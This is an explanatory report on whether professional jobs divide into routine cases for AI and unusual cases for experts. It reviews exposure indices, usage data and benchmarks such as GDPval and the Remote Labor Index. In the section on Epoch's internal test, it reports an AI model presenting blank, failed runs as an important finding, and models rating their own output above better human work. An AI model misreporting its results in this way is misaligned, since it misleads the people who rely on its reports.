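# Can white-collar occupations be split into routine tasks for AI and tail cases for experts?

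## What does the claim about routine work and tail cases say?

White-collar occupations are those in which people work mainly with information and judgement, such as law, medicine, engineering, accounting and management. Economists and technology executives disagree about how much of this work artificial intelligence (AI) will take over. A common forecast is that AI will do the routine part of professional work, and people will keep the unusual cases, where the ordinary method fails and someone with long experience has to decide.

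Suppose a lawyer reviews two hundred shop leases a year for a retail chain. Nearly all follow a familiar form. The lawyer finds the clauses on rent, repairs, subletting and early termination, compares them with what the client normally accepts, and writes a short note on anything out of line. A handful are unusual. In one, two later agreements have amended the same schedule in contradictory ways. In another, the landlord's right to grant the lease depends on a family settlement from the 1950s. If the forecast is right, software will review the ordinary leases and the lawyer will spend the year on the unusual ones.

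Some people do not expect that arrangement to last, or to arrive at all. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known forecast of large-scale replacement, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, went further, predicting that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months (quoted in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*). By June 2026, Suleyman instead expected AI to automate mundane tasks without taking over white-collar jobs in that period, which is close to the claim about routine work (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Amodei also gave a milder forecast in May 2026, but a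 month later he returned to warning that lasting job loss may be intrinsic to the technology (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

Other forecasters expect expert work to endure. The economist David Autor argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI can make expertise more valuable to people who already have a grounding in their field, though he presents this as attainable rather than as a prediction. A third group, which Tawil (2026) calls "the patient" in *The AI Labor Debate*, expects slow change. Tawil places the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in this group, which thinks AI will displace and complement labour over several decades. The group sees unusual cases mainly as one of the things that slow adoption. Much of the dispute is over whether these cases only delay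 AI adoption or will remain work for people.

### Occupations, tasks and cases

An occupation is a family of jobs with similar duties, such as lawyer or radiologist. A task is "a unit of work activity that produces output", a definition that Epoch AI, a research group, takes from earlier work by Autor. Drafting a contract clause and reading a scan are both tasks. A case is one instance of a task, such as drafting a particular clause or reading a particular patient's scan.

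Economists study tasks because an occupation can keep its name while its work changes. Epoch AI points out that secretaries and software engineers do very different work than they did forty years ago, yet technology has not automated either occupation as a whole. A forecast about an occupation can be wrong even when it correctly predicts that a machine can do one of its tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton's advice ten years ago to stop training radiologists. Radiologists detect abnormalities, but they also check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the results and sign the report.

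### What "routine" used to mean

The idea that machines do the routine work and people do the rest is older than current AI. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) is its standard statement in economics. The paper calls a task "routine" if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A plainer term is *codifiable task*, meaning one that explicit rules can describe completely. Calculation and record-keeping are codifiable. So is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, because the same motion works every time.

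For many other tasks, nobody could write the rules. Autor and colleagues drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person may study the theory of the motor car thoroughly and still be unable to drive. Knowledge that people use but cannot state is called *tacit knowledge*, and in 2003 tasks that depended on it looked firmly beyond the reach of computers. Autor and colleagues included driving through city traffic, reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, medical diagnosis and legal writing among these tasks.

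Their model shows why the remaining human work might gain from automation. Write R for routine labour, C for computer capital, N for nonroutine labour and Q for output. Then

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

R and C are inside the same bracket because a computer is a perfect substitute for a worker on routine tasks. As computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work must fall too. N is outside the bracket, so more computing makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. If β is one half and routine input quadruples while N stays fixed, an extra hour of nonroutine work adds twice as much output as before. For example, a lawyer with a fast search tool is worth more than one without it. All this depends on the assumption that routine and nonroutine work are imperfect substitutes, so no amount of cheap searching can replace advice.

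American data fitted the model well. Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of job requirements with census and survey records from 1960 to 1998, and scored each kind of task on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the score for routine cognitive tasks fell from 53.1 to 44.4, while the score for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, rose from 50.7 to 62.2. The model accounted for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates over those years. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same.

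### Why learning from examples changed the meaning

Autor and colleagues wrote that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization. They noted that pattern-recognition software such as neural networks was under development but had played little part so far. Software of that kind later made it possible to computerize such tasks.

A programmer who wants conventional software to spot a harsh repair clause has to specify what makes a repair clause harsh. A system that learns from examples instead receives thousands of clauses that lawyers have already marked as harsh or acceptable, and training adjusts the system's numbers until its output agrees with those marks. The lawyers' tacit knowledge shapes the result even though none of them put it into words. In 2024, Autor therefore reversed the old contrast, describing AI as good at acquiring tacit knowledge and unreliable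 with facts and numbers. The second part of that description has become less accurate. By April 2026, Tawil could cite leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who said they had almost entirely automated their own coding, which requires following rules carefully. The point about tacit knowledge still holds, and Epoch AI likewise notes that tasks once rated nonroutine became steadily more open to automation.

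"Routine" therefore no longer means "codifiable", so the forecast about professional work needs two different terms. A *routine case* is one that a known method handles correctly, whether or not anyone can write the method down as rules. A *tail case* is an infrequent case that needs expert judgement because the usual method fails or cannot be trusted. The name comes from the tail, or thin end, of a statistical distribution.

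Whether a task is codifiable doesn't determine whether a case is routine or a tail case. Reading handwritten cheques was never a codifiable task, but most cheques are routine cases. Calculating next year's rent from a price index is fully codifiable, but it produces a tail case in the year the statistical office stops publishing the index. A difficult case can also be routine. A long lease full of cross-references may exhaust a junior lawyer even though the standard method works on it.

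AI's reliance on learning from examples may also explain why people came to divide the work by how rare cases are, since rare cases leave fewer examples to learn from. This is a reason to expect AI to be weaker in the tail, but it doesn't prove that AI must fail there. Autor thinks AI can combine formal rules with acquired experience to support, or even make, one-off decisions with high stakes. If that is right, AI and experts will work together on tail cases, and people with less training may take over some of the work experts now do on them.

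### Two ways to divide a job

The work on the leases can be divided between lawyer and software by task or by case. In a split by task, the software extracts the clauses and does the legal research for every lease, and the lawyer advises the client on every lease. In a split by case, the software handles all the work on the ordinary leases, and the lawyer handles all the work on the strange ones.

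Forecasters often don't say which split they mean. When Amodei speaks of automating 90% of a job and leaving people the other 10%, that 10% could be a tenth of the tasks or a tenth of the cases. A lawyer with two hundred files would still open all of them if one task in ten were left, but only twenty if one case in ten were left.

Narayanan's version combines a split by task with a split by case. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely, and people to keep what economists sometimes call "interstitial tasks", including working out what to do next. That sounds like a split by task, but Narayanan's reason is that nobody can be sure AI will do a halfway reasonable job on a case unlike anything done before. Specifying a task in this sense also requires less than codifying it. A client who asks for a list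 of every lease that forbids subletting has said exactly what to produce without explaining how to find those leases.

Some jobs can be divided by task but not by case, or the reverse. If a lawyer mainly bargains with landlords, software can prepare the research and first draft for each negotiation, so the job divides by task. It hardly divides by case, because landlords with ordinary leases want someone to bargain with as much as landlords with strange ones do. A job that consists only of giving opinions on finished leases is harder to divide by task. Whether a harsh repair clause matters depends on the rent, the length of the term and the state of the building, so a lawyer can't judge it from an extract. Separating the reading from the advising therefore saves little, because the adviser has to read the lease anyway. The job may still divide by case, since a lease on the client's own standard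 form may not need a lawyer, and software could handle all of it.

Splitting the work by task can fail at the handover between software and person, which happens in every case. A split by case depends instead on sorting the cases correctly before the work begins, or at least before it is too late to change course.

### What the claim needs

For the forecast to come true in an occupation, AI has to handle the common cases to a professional standard, and being right most of the time is not enough. If software misreads two of every hundred ordinary leases and nothing shows which two, a careful lawyer still has the routine work of checking all hundred.

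Someone, or some system, must also recognise a tail case before anyone acts on a wrong answer. Autor gives the example of an amateur who sets out to replace an old fuse box with the help of an online video and discovers, "inevitably, but not immediately", that the box is not quite like the one in the video. By then the work is under way, and there is a risk of shock or fire whether the amateur stops or carries on. An electrician might have noticed the difference at the start. A good record on ordinary fuse boxes would not have helped the amateur, and an excellent average score on leases would not help software that fails to recognise an unusual one.

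The claim also requires that routine work can be separated from the rest of the job at a bearable cost. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, the economists Garicano, Li and Wu argue that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split up one worker's tasks. This leads them to doubt that difficulty protects professionals. According to their book *Messy Jobs*, as summarised in Capitalisn't's *The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, the jobs that survive are the messiest, not the hardest. On this view, a brilliant specialist who receives clearly separated problems could be easier to replace than an office manager whose duties are intertwined. This directly challenges the idea that experts can rely on hard tail cases for work.

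The remaining condition is that training must keep producing people who can handle the tail. Autor observes that professionals acquire judgement through years of supervised practice, much as apprentices do. Young lawyers get much of that practice from ordinary leases. Amodei's 2025 warning about job loss is directly relevant because it was about entry-level jobs in particular. A firm could give its routine cases to AI and keep its senior lawyers for the unusual ones, and this could work well until those lawyers retire and the firm has too few trained people to replace them.

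Even if all four conditions hold, they don't determine how many people an occupation employs. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. The division of labour works, because the employee handles the purchases the kiosks cannot, but three jobs are gone. Fewer jobs would be lost if lower prices brought in enough new customers. Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code may be almost limitless. But farming's share of American workers fell from about 35% in 1900 to about 1% in 2022, even though people were not eating less.

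## How are task lists turned into forecasts for occupations?

Most forecasts of what AI will do to an occupation begin with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The current version covers 923 occupations and lists 18,796 tasks across them, along with workers' survey answers about how often they do each task and how important it is. To estimate an occupation's *exposure*, a researcher takes its list of tasks, scores each one for what AI can do, gives each a weight and adds up the results:

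exposure = sum of (weight × score) over all the occupation's tasks

The weights add up to 1 and the scores run from 0 to 1, so exposure also lies between 0 and 1. It measures the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, not job loss.

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In its main scheme, a task scores 1 if a worker using such a model could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. It scores 0.5 if that saving would need extra software built around the model, and 0 if AI could not save that much time even with the software.

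### A paralegal's five tasks

Take an imaginary paralegal with only five tasks.

| Task | Score | Equal weight | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching case law | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Drafting standard letters and forms | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Updating files in the firm's own system | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Interviewing witnesses | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Taking papers to court | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

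With equal weights, exposure is 0.20 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) = 0.50. Weighted by working time, it is 0.30 + 0.35 + (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.75. A study that counts occupations with exposure above 0.5 would include this paralegal under time weights but not equal weights.

If AI exactly halved the time for the two tasks that score 1, the paralegal would save about a third of the week, so an exposure of 0.75 doesn't mean that AI can do three-quarters of the job.

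O*NET asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes, so time weights are hard to estimate. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) converted the frequency answers into yearly counts, with 260 for a daily task and 2,080 for one done hourly or more, and treated every occurrence as equally long. By this measure, an occupation's three most frequent tasks take up about 31% of its work on average, although the median occupation has 19 tasks. Estimates of AI's reach also depend on whether tasks are weighted by employment or by wages. Tasks that language models with extra software could speed up make up 42% of employment but 52% of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them.

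Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. It counts a three-week arbitration held once a year as one occurrence and an hourly phone call as 2,080, even though much expert work is infrequent and lengthy, like the arbitration.

### From 47% to 9% to 80%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced the first economy-wide estimate for AI in 2013. According to Epoch AI's literature review, they asked AI researchers whether machines could fully automate each of 70 occupations in the near future. They then fitted a statistical model linking the answers to nine O*NET measures of perception and manipulation, creativity and social intelligence, all areas where machines did badly. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for every other occupation, and classed those above 70% as high risk. These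 occupations accounted for 47% of American jobs. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, recall that the figure drew enormous media attention and equally intense criticism of the method.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published the best-known correction in 2016. They used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work to estimate how much each task contributed to Frey and Osborne's scores. This lowered the estimated high-risk share to 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

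Both numbers rest on the same guesses by AI researchers, so the gap between them comes from how the guesses were applied to jobs, not from different views of what machines can do. Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper the same probability, so the whole occupation fell either above or below the cutoff. Arntz and colleagues could give two bookkeepers different scores. One who also trained colleagues and dealt with clients might fall below the cutoff while the other stayed above it.

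Eloundou and colleagues had people with experience of language models, and GPT-4, rate whether AI could halve the time a task takes, rather than whether it could take over an occupation. They found that about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed in this sense, and about 19% had at least half. The 80% isn't comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47%, because it includes jobs in which AI could speed up only one task in ten. They also didn't predict when employers would adopt the technology, or separate *automation*, in which AI completes a step without a person, from *augmentation*, in which a person does or checks the step with AI's help.

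Their results depended heavily on assumptions about software. According to the human raters, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model on its own. Counting other generative models and extra software raised the share to as much as 49%.

Different jobs also score highly on the newer measures. Frey and Osborne's high-risk jobs were often low-paid and repetitive, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid jobs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) measures this reversal with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when their orders are opposite. Its index of exposure to generative AI has a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures built for generative AI. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, describes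 the same shift from routine jobs towards "brain work".

The ILO's index, by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023), separates automation from augmentation. They extended the task method to employment data from 48 countries and found more potential for augmentation than for automation at every level of national income. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports the index's estimates for automation as 5.5% of employment in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones. These estimates are much smaller than the 80% headline figure, which includes jobs that AI could change but not take over.

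### Why current measures disagree

Language models now do most of the scoring, and the results depend on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Michelle Yin reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across four models, including the original GPT-4. When the team linked the scores to county employment data, exposure appeared to reduce employment under one model's ratings and to increase it under another's, though by an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

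Progress since GPT-4 may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5, a model from the same year, rates them as much less exposed. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that the largest disagreements concern supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Scores for purely physical or purely written work are more stable.

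How studies treat software that doesn't exist yet makes an even bigger difference. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied the credit of 0.5 that Eloundou and colleagues give to tasks needing extra software or the ability to read images. The number of Americans working in occupations with exposure above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million if such tasks get no credit to 74.1 million if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle which credit is right, because the choice depends on how much unrealised potential to count as exposure today.

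They also built their own index, using seven models, passages from news and research as evidence, and weights fitted to actual use of Claude. At the usual credit of 0.5, the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters falls from 0.96 to 0.21, so a court reporter would get opposite advice about retraining depending on which index the adviser used.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2026 study in which Gimbel and colleagues compared seven leading exposure measures. The measures agreed least about the most exposed occupations, so they are least reliable for the jobs that forecasters care most about.

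### Counting what people do with AI

Instead of relying on raters, researchers can measure how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to O*NET tasks. In March 2026 the company added a measure named "observed exposure". Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI's Impact on Labor Markets* explains that this measure identifies which of the tasks that AI could speed up already involve automated use of AI at work.

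Mouchel and colleagues describe how Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory calculate Claude's observed use in an occupation. A task counts only if the data contain at least 100 work-related uses and Eloundou and colleagues' score for it is at least 0.5. The economists then weight each counted task by a factor between 0.5 and 1, which is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work through it with Claude. Even in computing and mathematical occupations, which have taken up AI fastest, Claude's observed use covers only 33% of tasks, while language models could speed up 94%.

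The filter excludes Claude use from the measure when a task has a score of 0, however heavy that use is. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore argues that such hybrid scores can't serve as independent evidence of adoption. Claude users also aren't representative of the workforce. When Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted usage-based data to match official employment shares, estimates shrank by 42 to 93%. Low use of Claude may mean only that people use another tool, such as a specialised legal product.

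Usage data also may not distinguish routine cases from tail cases. A lawyer may give an AI the ordinary leases but not the unusual ones, and the data would show only that lawyers use AI to review leases.

### Adding the cost of mistakes

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to estimate more closely which work firms would hand over to AI. They broke O*NET's tasks into 2,087 smaller activities and had four language models rate each for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. An activity gets the full combined score of 1 only if AI can do it well and mistakes would do little harm. If a mistake could bring a lawsuit, the score can't exceed 0.3, however capable the AI. If a mistake could injure or kill someone, the score is 0.

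Each task then gets the lowest score among its activities. If AI can write four parts of a report perfectly but a mistake in the fifth could kill somebody, the task scores 0, whereas a plain average would be 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the tasks' importance ratings. Only 41 of the 923 occupations, or 4.4%, score at least 0.60. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, and oral surgeons score 0.

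Gao and Huang derived the surgeons' score from the rule, not from observations in hospitals. They describe the cut-offs as rough values until data from insurers and legal settlements are available. When they tested looser and stricter rules, the ranking of occupations hardly changed, but the scores did. So the index may be somewhat useful for comparing editors with roofers, but it can't be used to predict how many editors will lose their jobs.

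### What one score per task leaves out

Gao and Huang justify their risk score partly by AI's unpredictable failures in rare cases. But they give each activity a single score, so a contract on the firm's standard form gets the same risk level as one unlike any seen before. Every measure described so far has this limitation.

Suppose 190 of the lawyer's two hundred leases are ordinary and take an hour each, while the other ten are strange and take ten hours each, for a total of 290 hours. AI cuts each ordinary lease to six minutes but doesn't help with the strange ones. The total falls to 119 hours, a saving of 59%, and lease review scores 1. Now suppose the strange leases take twenty hours each. The total falls from 390 hours to 219, a saving of 44%, and lease review scores 0 unless extra software could save enough additional time. The score can drop even though the AI still handles 95% of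 the leases just as well.

The score would also be 1 if AI cut the time spent on every lease by 59%, whether the lease was unusual or ordinary. An exposure score therefore doesn't show whether the work splits by task or by case.

Raters who are asked to explain their ratings notice that task descriptions leave out details they need. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a 2022 OECD exercise in which 12 experts judged whether AI could do 13 tasks from vocational exams. They were divided on four. One task was to build a 3D computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify whether the part belonged to a cup or a car, so the experts had to guess. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings than those with long ones, perhaps because short descriptions leave out complications. O*NET's task descriptions are also short, usually a single sentence.

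Some researchers have tried to fix this. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split compound tasks such as "diagnose and repair heating systems" into mental work (the diagnosis) and manual work (the repair), but each part still includes both easy and hard cases. Gupta and Kumar cut a task's score by 20% if its description contains words such as "emergency" or "judgment call". This adjustment accounts for some exceptions, but tasks that sound routine can also have many, and a keyword search will miss those.

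### Fixed jobs and uneven adoption

The formula also treats a job's current tasks as fixed. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks doesn't represent how people really do a job, and economists who study how tasks depend on each other make the same objection more strongly. O*NET updates its lists, but slowly and only after jobs have changed.

Gupta and Kumar think the usual reading of exposure is too reassuring because it assumes that AI takes some tasks and the occupation survives around the rest. They expect AI agents, which carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal, to change the job's boundaries. If agents can close a company's monthly accounts 80% as well as a bookkeeper, and one reviewer can catch the errors of fifty agents, the firm has little reason to give its bookkeepers the leftover tasks. It would abolish the role and keep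 a small team for exceptions, just as the shop with self-checkout kiosks kept one employee. These figures are hypothetical, however, and the scores depend on assumed adoption rates.

Whether firms adopt a feasible use depends on much more than the task. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 40.2% of American working time is spent on tasks whose mental demands AI can meet, that need no physical equipment and that face no serious regulatory barrier. Professional standards, law or the need for a morally responsible person block AI from tasks that take up another 19.6%. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the same tasks were exposed to automation of any kind, not only AI, under the conditions of 124 economies. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements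 changed from exposed to not exposed when local conditions replaced American ones.

### Checks against later employment

Defenders of exposure scores reply that they never meant the scores as forecasts of job loss. Mouchel and colleagues call exposure a signal of where a technology is plausibly applicable, and Yin, who criticizes the measures, still wants researchers to keep them and report a range. The scores have some support as a guide to where AI may be used. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, cites a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which actual use correlated above 0.7 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Those scores date from 2023, when there was little usage data to base them on.

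Individual scores have predicted unemployment poorly. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) used monthly records of unemployment benefits by occupation from every US state for 2010 to 2020 to measure how much of the variation in unemployment risk each older score could explain. Frey and Osborne's score explained 0.1%, and Arntz and colleagues' explained the most, at 10.7%. All the scores together explained 29.1%. Adding them to a model that already accounted for skills, education, place and time raised the explained share from 57.9% to 76.2%.

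The combined result suggests that different scores capture different parts of what happened. But Frank and colleagues chose the weights using the unemployment records and checked them on records held back from the same decade. Nobody could have known those weights in 2013. The data also end before ChatGPT, so they can't be used to test the scores that matter most for professional work now.

Dominski and Lee (2025) rescored tasks with newer models and compared employment around the start of 2023 with employment two years later. Lund and colleagues report that, in this study, an extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and with shorter hours. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* describes a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found no evidence that language models were affecting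 American employment or wages.

The timing makes it harder to blame AI even where exposed workers have done worse. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) tracks unemployment risk by quarter and finds that prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Something else must have started the decline, and researchers who compare only the years before and after the release could attribute the effects of that earlier cause to AI. Studies of company payrolls that sort workers by exposure carry the same risk.

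## Which professional tasks can AI already do?

Exposure scores rest on raters' judgements about what AI could do. A more direct method is to give an AI professional work and have qualified people grade the result. Scores on such tests vary widely, even for the same model. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solves 97.6% of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions with definite answers. It scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which AI agents carry out office workflows in business software.

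### Single pieces of work with a full brief

The best-known test of AI on professional work is GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large industries. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied a good answer to each, in the form of a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. A typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation compared the AI's version with the expert's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the AI's version at least as good as the expert's.

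In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI only as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, but 83% is well above that. The score doesn't show how bad the other 17% were, because a slightly clumsy memo and a memo with a ruinous mistake both count as one loss.

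GDPval's briefs are unusually complete. In one task, an audio technician has to produce a stage plan for a touring band. The brief specifies which musicians use earpieces, which instruments need their own connection, where the drummer's loudspeaker should stand ("at about the 10 o'clock position") and in which direction to number the speakers. A technician would normally have to ask the band for most of this. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut some of the context from their briefs, GPT-5 did worse.

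OpenAI left GDPval out of its published results for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models do appear on a leaderboard named GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, but it measures something different. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes blind comparisons between the work of two models, which the company converts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

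1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the ratings with 1866 points. The scale sets one version of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. The next two models were within ten points of the lead, which is less than the margin of error. The ratings compare models with each other, not with people. If every model became twice as good, the ratings might not change, and the leading model's work could be better or worse than a professional's.

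Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists with its tests of computer use, also covers a wide range of fields. GPT-6 Astra scores 59.3%, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. These scores show steady progress but also many failures. OpenAI publishes no human score for comparison, so the results don't show how close the agents are to a professional.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET's categories, even though AI's effects are very uneven across the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, where they expect the most capable models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but the broader selection is more useful for studying white-collar occupations in general,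 because most office work is not in specialized fields like chip design.

### Whole projects for a paying client

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI, collected 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators then judge whether a client would find it at least as good as the paid professional's work.

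When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

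The sixfold increase is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved, because the Center also gave the newer agents better conditions. These included up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until one passed or the budget ran out. The Center allowed $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. The test is still fair, since a firm deciding whether to use an agent would want to know what it can do under good conditions.

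One commission asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen, but a client would have noticed this only by opening the model. *Verification cost* is the time and skill a person needs to check AI output before relying on it. For this bathroom, it includes knowing how to use 3D design software.

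The Center tried to reduce that cost by building an automated judge, which it adjusted until its acceptance rate on older models matched the human evaluators' rate. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress. A client can't rely on it to determine whether the work is good enough, because judging a project takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack.

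### Work at a research organisation

The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger attempt that October. Six models each tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research planning and research on data centres. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

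Epoch graded the results on the same criteria it would use for an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the criteria it met may have been the easy ones. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

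The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where they had to decide what mattered. GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those blank results as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart held so much information that the point was lost, whereas Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

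A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness when they have to check their own work.

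Epoch's test covers only eleven tasks at one research organisation, so it is weak evidence about accountancy or nursing administration. But it is closer than the other tests to how an actual employer would judge the work, because Epoch knows exactly what it wants and would use the result.

### Why scores fall on larger pieces of work

In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones. This result doesn't support the obvious explanation that AI struggles with large projects because they take longer. Some models took minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing a piece of music.

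GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the expert in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects acceptably. Length can't explain much of that gap, since the median project takes 11.5 hours and a typical GDPval task takes seven. Some of it comes from the type of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound, and agents are still bad at using the software for making them.

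Missing context explains more. In GDPval, someone has already worked out what the client needs and written it down. At Epoch, the models had to infer the house style from examples and decide which results a reader would care about. In February 2026, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham argued in an Epoch AI report that the tasks in tests of economic value are too self-contained to indicate full automation. The test Burnham and colleagues ran eight months later supports that argument.

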